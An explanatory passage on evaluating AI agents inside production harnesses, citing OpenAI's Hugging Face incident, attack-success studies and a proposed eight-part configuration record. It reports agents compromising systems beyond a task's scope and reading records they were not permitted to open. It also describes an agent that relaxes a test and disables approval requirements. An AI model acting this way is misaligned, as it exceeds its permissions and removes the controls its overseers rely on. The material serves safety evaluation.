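OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident contains a rare comparison of the same behaviour with and without a production configuration. The incident occurred in evaluations that ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside the task's scope. In preliminary experiments, it found that a production harness and its standing instructions can reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100, compared with the simpler prompts the company uses for research.

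The result strongly supports the first premise, because OpenAI attributes the drop to the software and text around the model. It is much less useful as a forecast, because the ratio doesn't show how much harm remains. A hundredfold drop could take a rate from 50% to 0.5%, or from 5% to 0.05%. The experiment also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop depends on the model following its prompt. OpenAI calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

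Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the figure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident separately but says that confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside its scope (METR, 2026). In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) warn that the result is specific to one evaluation and doesn't establish a general multiplier for safety.

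In their coding experiments, Feng and colleagues tested nine models in both Codex and a minimal harness, Mini-SWE-agent. Attack success was higher in Codex for six of the models, and the other three were Qwen models. With approvals and the sandbox off, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 63.6% in Codex and 60.8% in Mini-SWE-agent. A production harness can apparently make one kind of harm much rarer and leave another about as common as before.

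OpenAI also applied Auto-review, its guard model for Codex, to recorded runs from the incident. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it assessed. Because the recordings were fixed, the test doesn't show what the agents would have done after a denial, or whether the actions Auto-review missed would have been enough for the attack to succeed.

Paired results would be more useful if developers published both rates, the number of runs, and a list of what changed between the two conditions. The Trajectory Labs comparison described earlier came closer to this for prompt injection, but its Codex runs without Auto-review also lacked the sandbox. A system card, the testing report a developer publishes with a model, could give results for the same attacks on three setups: the model with the product's tools but no checks, the same agent with one check, and the complete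 product. Readers could then see what the model resists by itself and what each layer adds.

Each of the three also needs a benign success rate. Bisconti and colleagues tested agents on office tasks that begin with harmless edits and later include a risky request. With GPT-5.3 in Codex, only 3.8% of the risky requests led to an unsafe change, but the harness also suppressed legitimate actions. Someone who saw only the 3.8% might credit Codex's safeguards with protection that came partly from the agent doing less. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate of unsafe changes was 20.5% in the researchers' simple harness and 24.4% in Claude Code.

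Tests of the complete product can also find flaws outside the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team tested ChatGPT Agent and found two security vulnerabilities in the system around the model.

### Recording the configuration

A score for a configuration is useful only if readers know what the configuration was. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of eight components, alongside the exact model version. The table lists these components for the shop's refund agent, with invented entries.

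| Component | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | One agent, with at most 30 tool calls per conversation |
| Context and memory | The current conversation and order; nothing kept afterwards |
| Tool and action interfaces | `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, with version numbers |
| Operational knowledge | The standing instructions, including the refund policy |
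| Sandboxing | Connections only to the order system and the mail server |
| Permission model | Refunds up to the amount paid, after the customer confirms; other changes denied |
| Verification and observability | A log of every proposed call, the verdict and the effect |
| Runtime and lifecycle | An explanation after each denial, and at most three further attempts |

Gertler and colleagues record sandboxing and permissions separately because either can fail without the other. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files it shouldn't, and an approval rule can't contain a program that has escaped its sandbox. HarnessCard, an earlier template for such records, puts both in a single field. If a product reported only a "security layer", readers couldn't tell which of the two failures it was exposed to.

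The record also has to cover changes during a run, since some agents can edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that relaxes a test, then gives a new tool permission to write, then disables the approval requirement for that tool. Each step might look minor, but together they remove most of the control. Attackers can exploit settings too. Bai and colleagues found that, in all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often when they targeted the stage where an agent's connections, credentials and policies are set up.

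A description of the rules doesn't show whether the agent followed them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), who developed the HarnessAudit auditing framework, argue that testers should examine the whole run, because an agent can give a correct final answer after reading records it wasn't permitted to open. They define a harness as including a permission policy and a policy on where information may flow, and they check each run against both using logs that the agent can't alter. For the refund agent, such logs would show attempted and executed violations separately.

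No law yet requires a standard description of the harness, though Gertler and colleagues find relevant documentation duties in the EU's AI Act and in laws in Colorado and South Korea. Their proposal rests mainly on experience with coding agents, and they say it still needs testing in other fields.

Developers might object that publishing the rules helps attackers find the gaps, which is also why KAIJU doesn't explain its denials. A public record could instead list each check's type, its version and the tools it covers, while auditors receive the full rules. Readers could then tell if a published score came from an agent with its approvals switched off.

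Another objection is the cost of testing, because every update creates a new configuration. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng and colleagues ran 86,496 trials on 51 combinations of model and harness, and the runs with timing records took about 4,763 hours in total. That is around 93 hours per combination, which testers can shorten by running many trials at once. A company that sells an agent could afford this for each major release. A small shop probably couldn't build such a test itself, so it would depend on a supplier that had tested an agent close to the one the shop will run.
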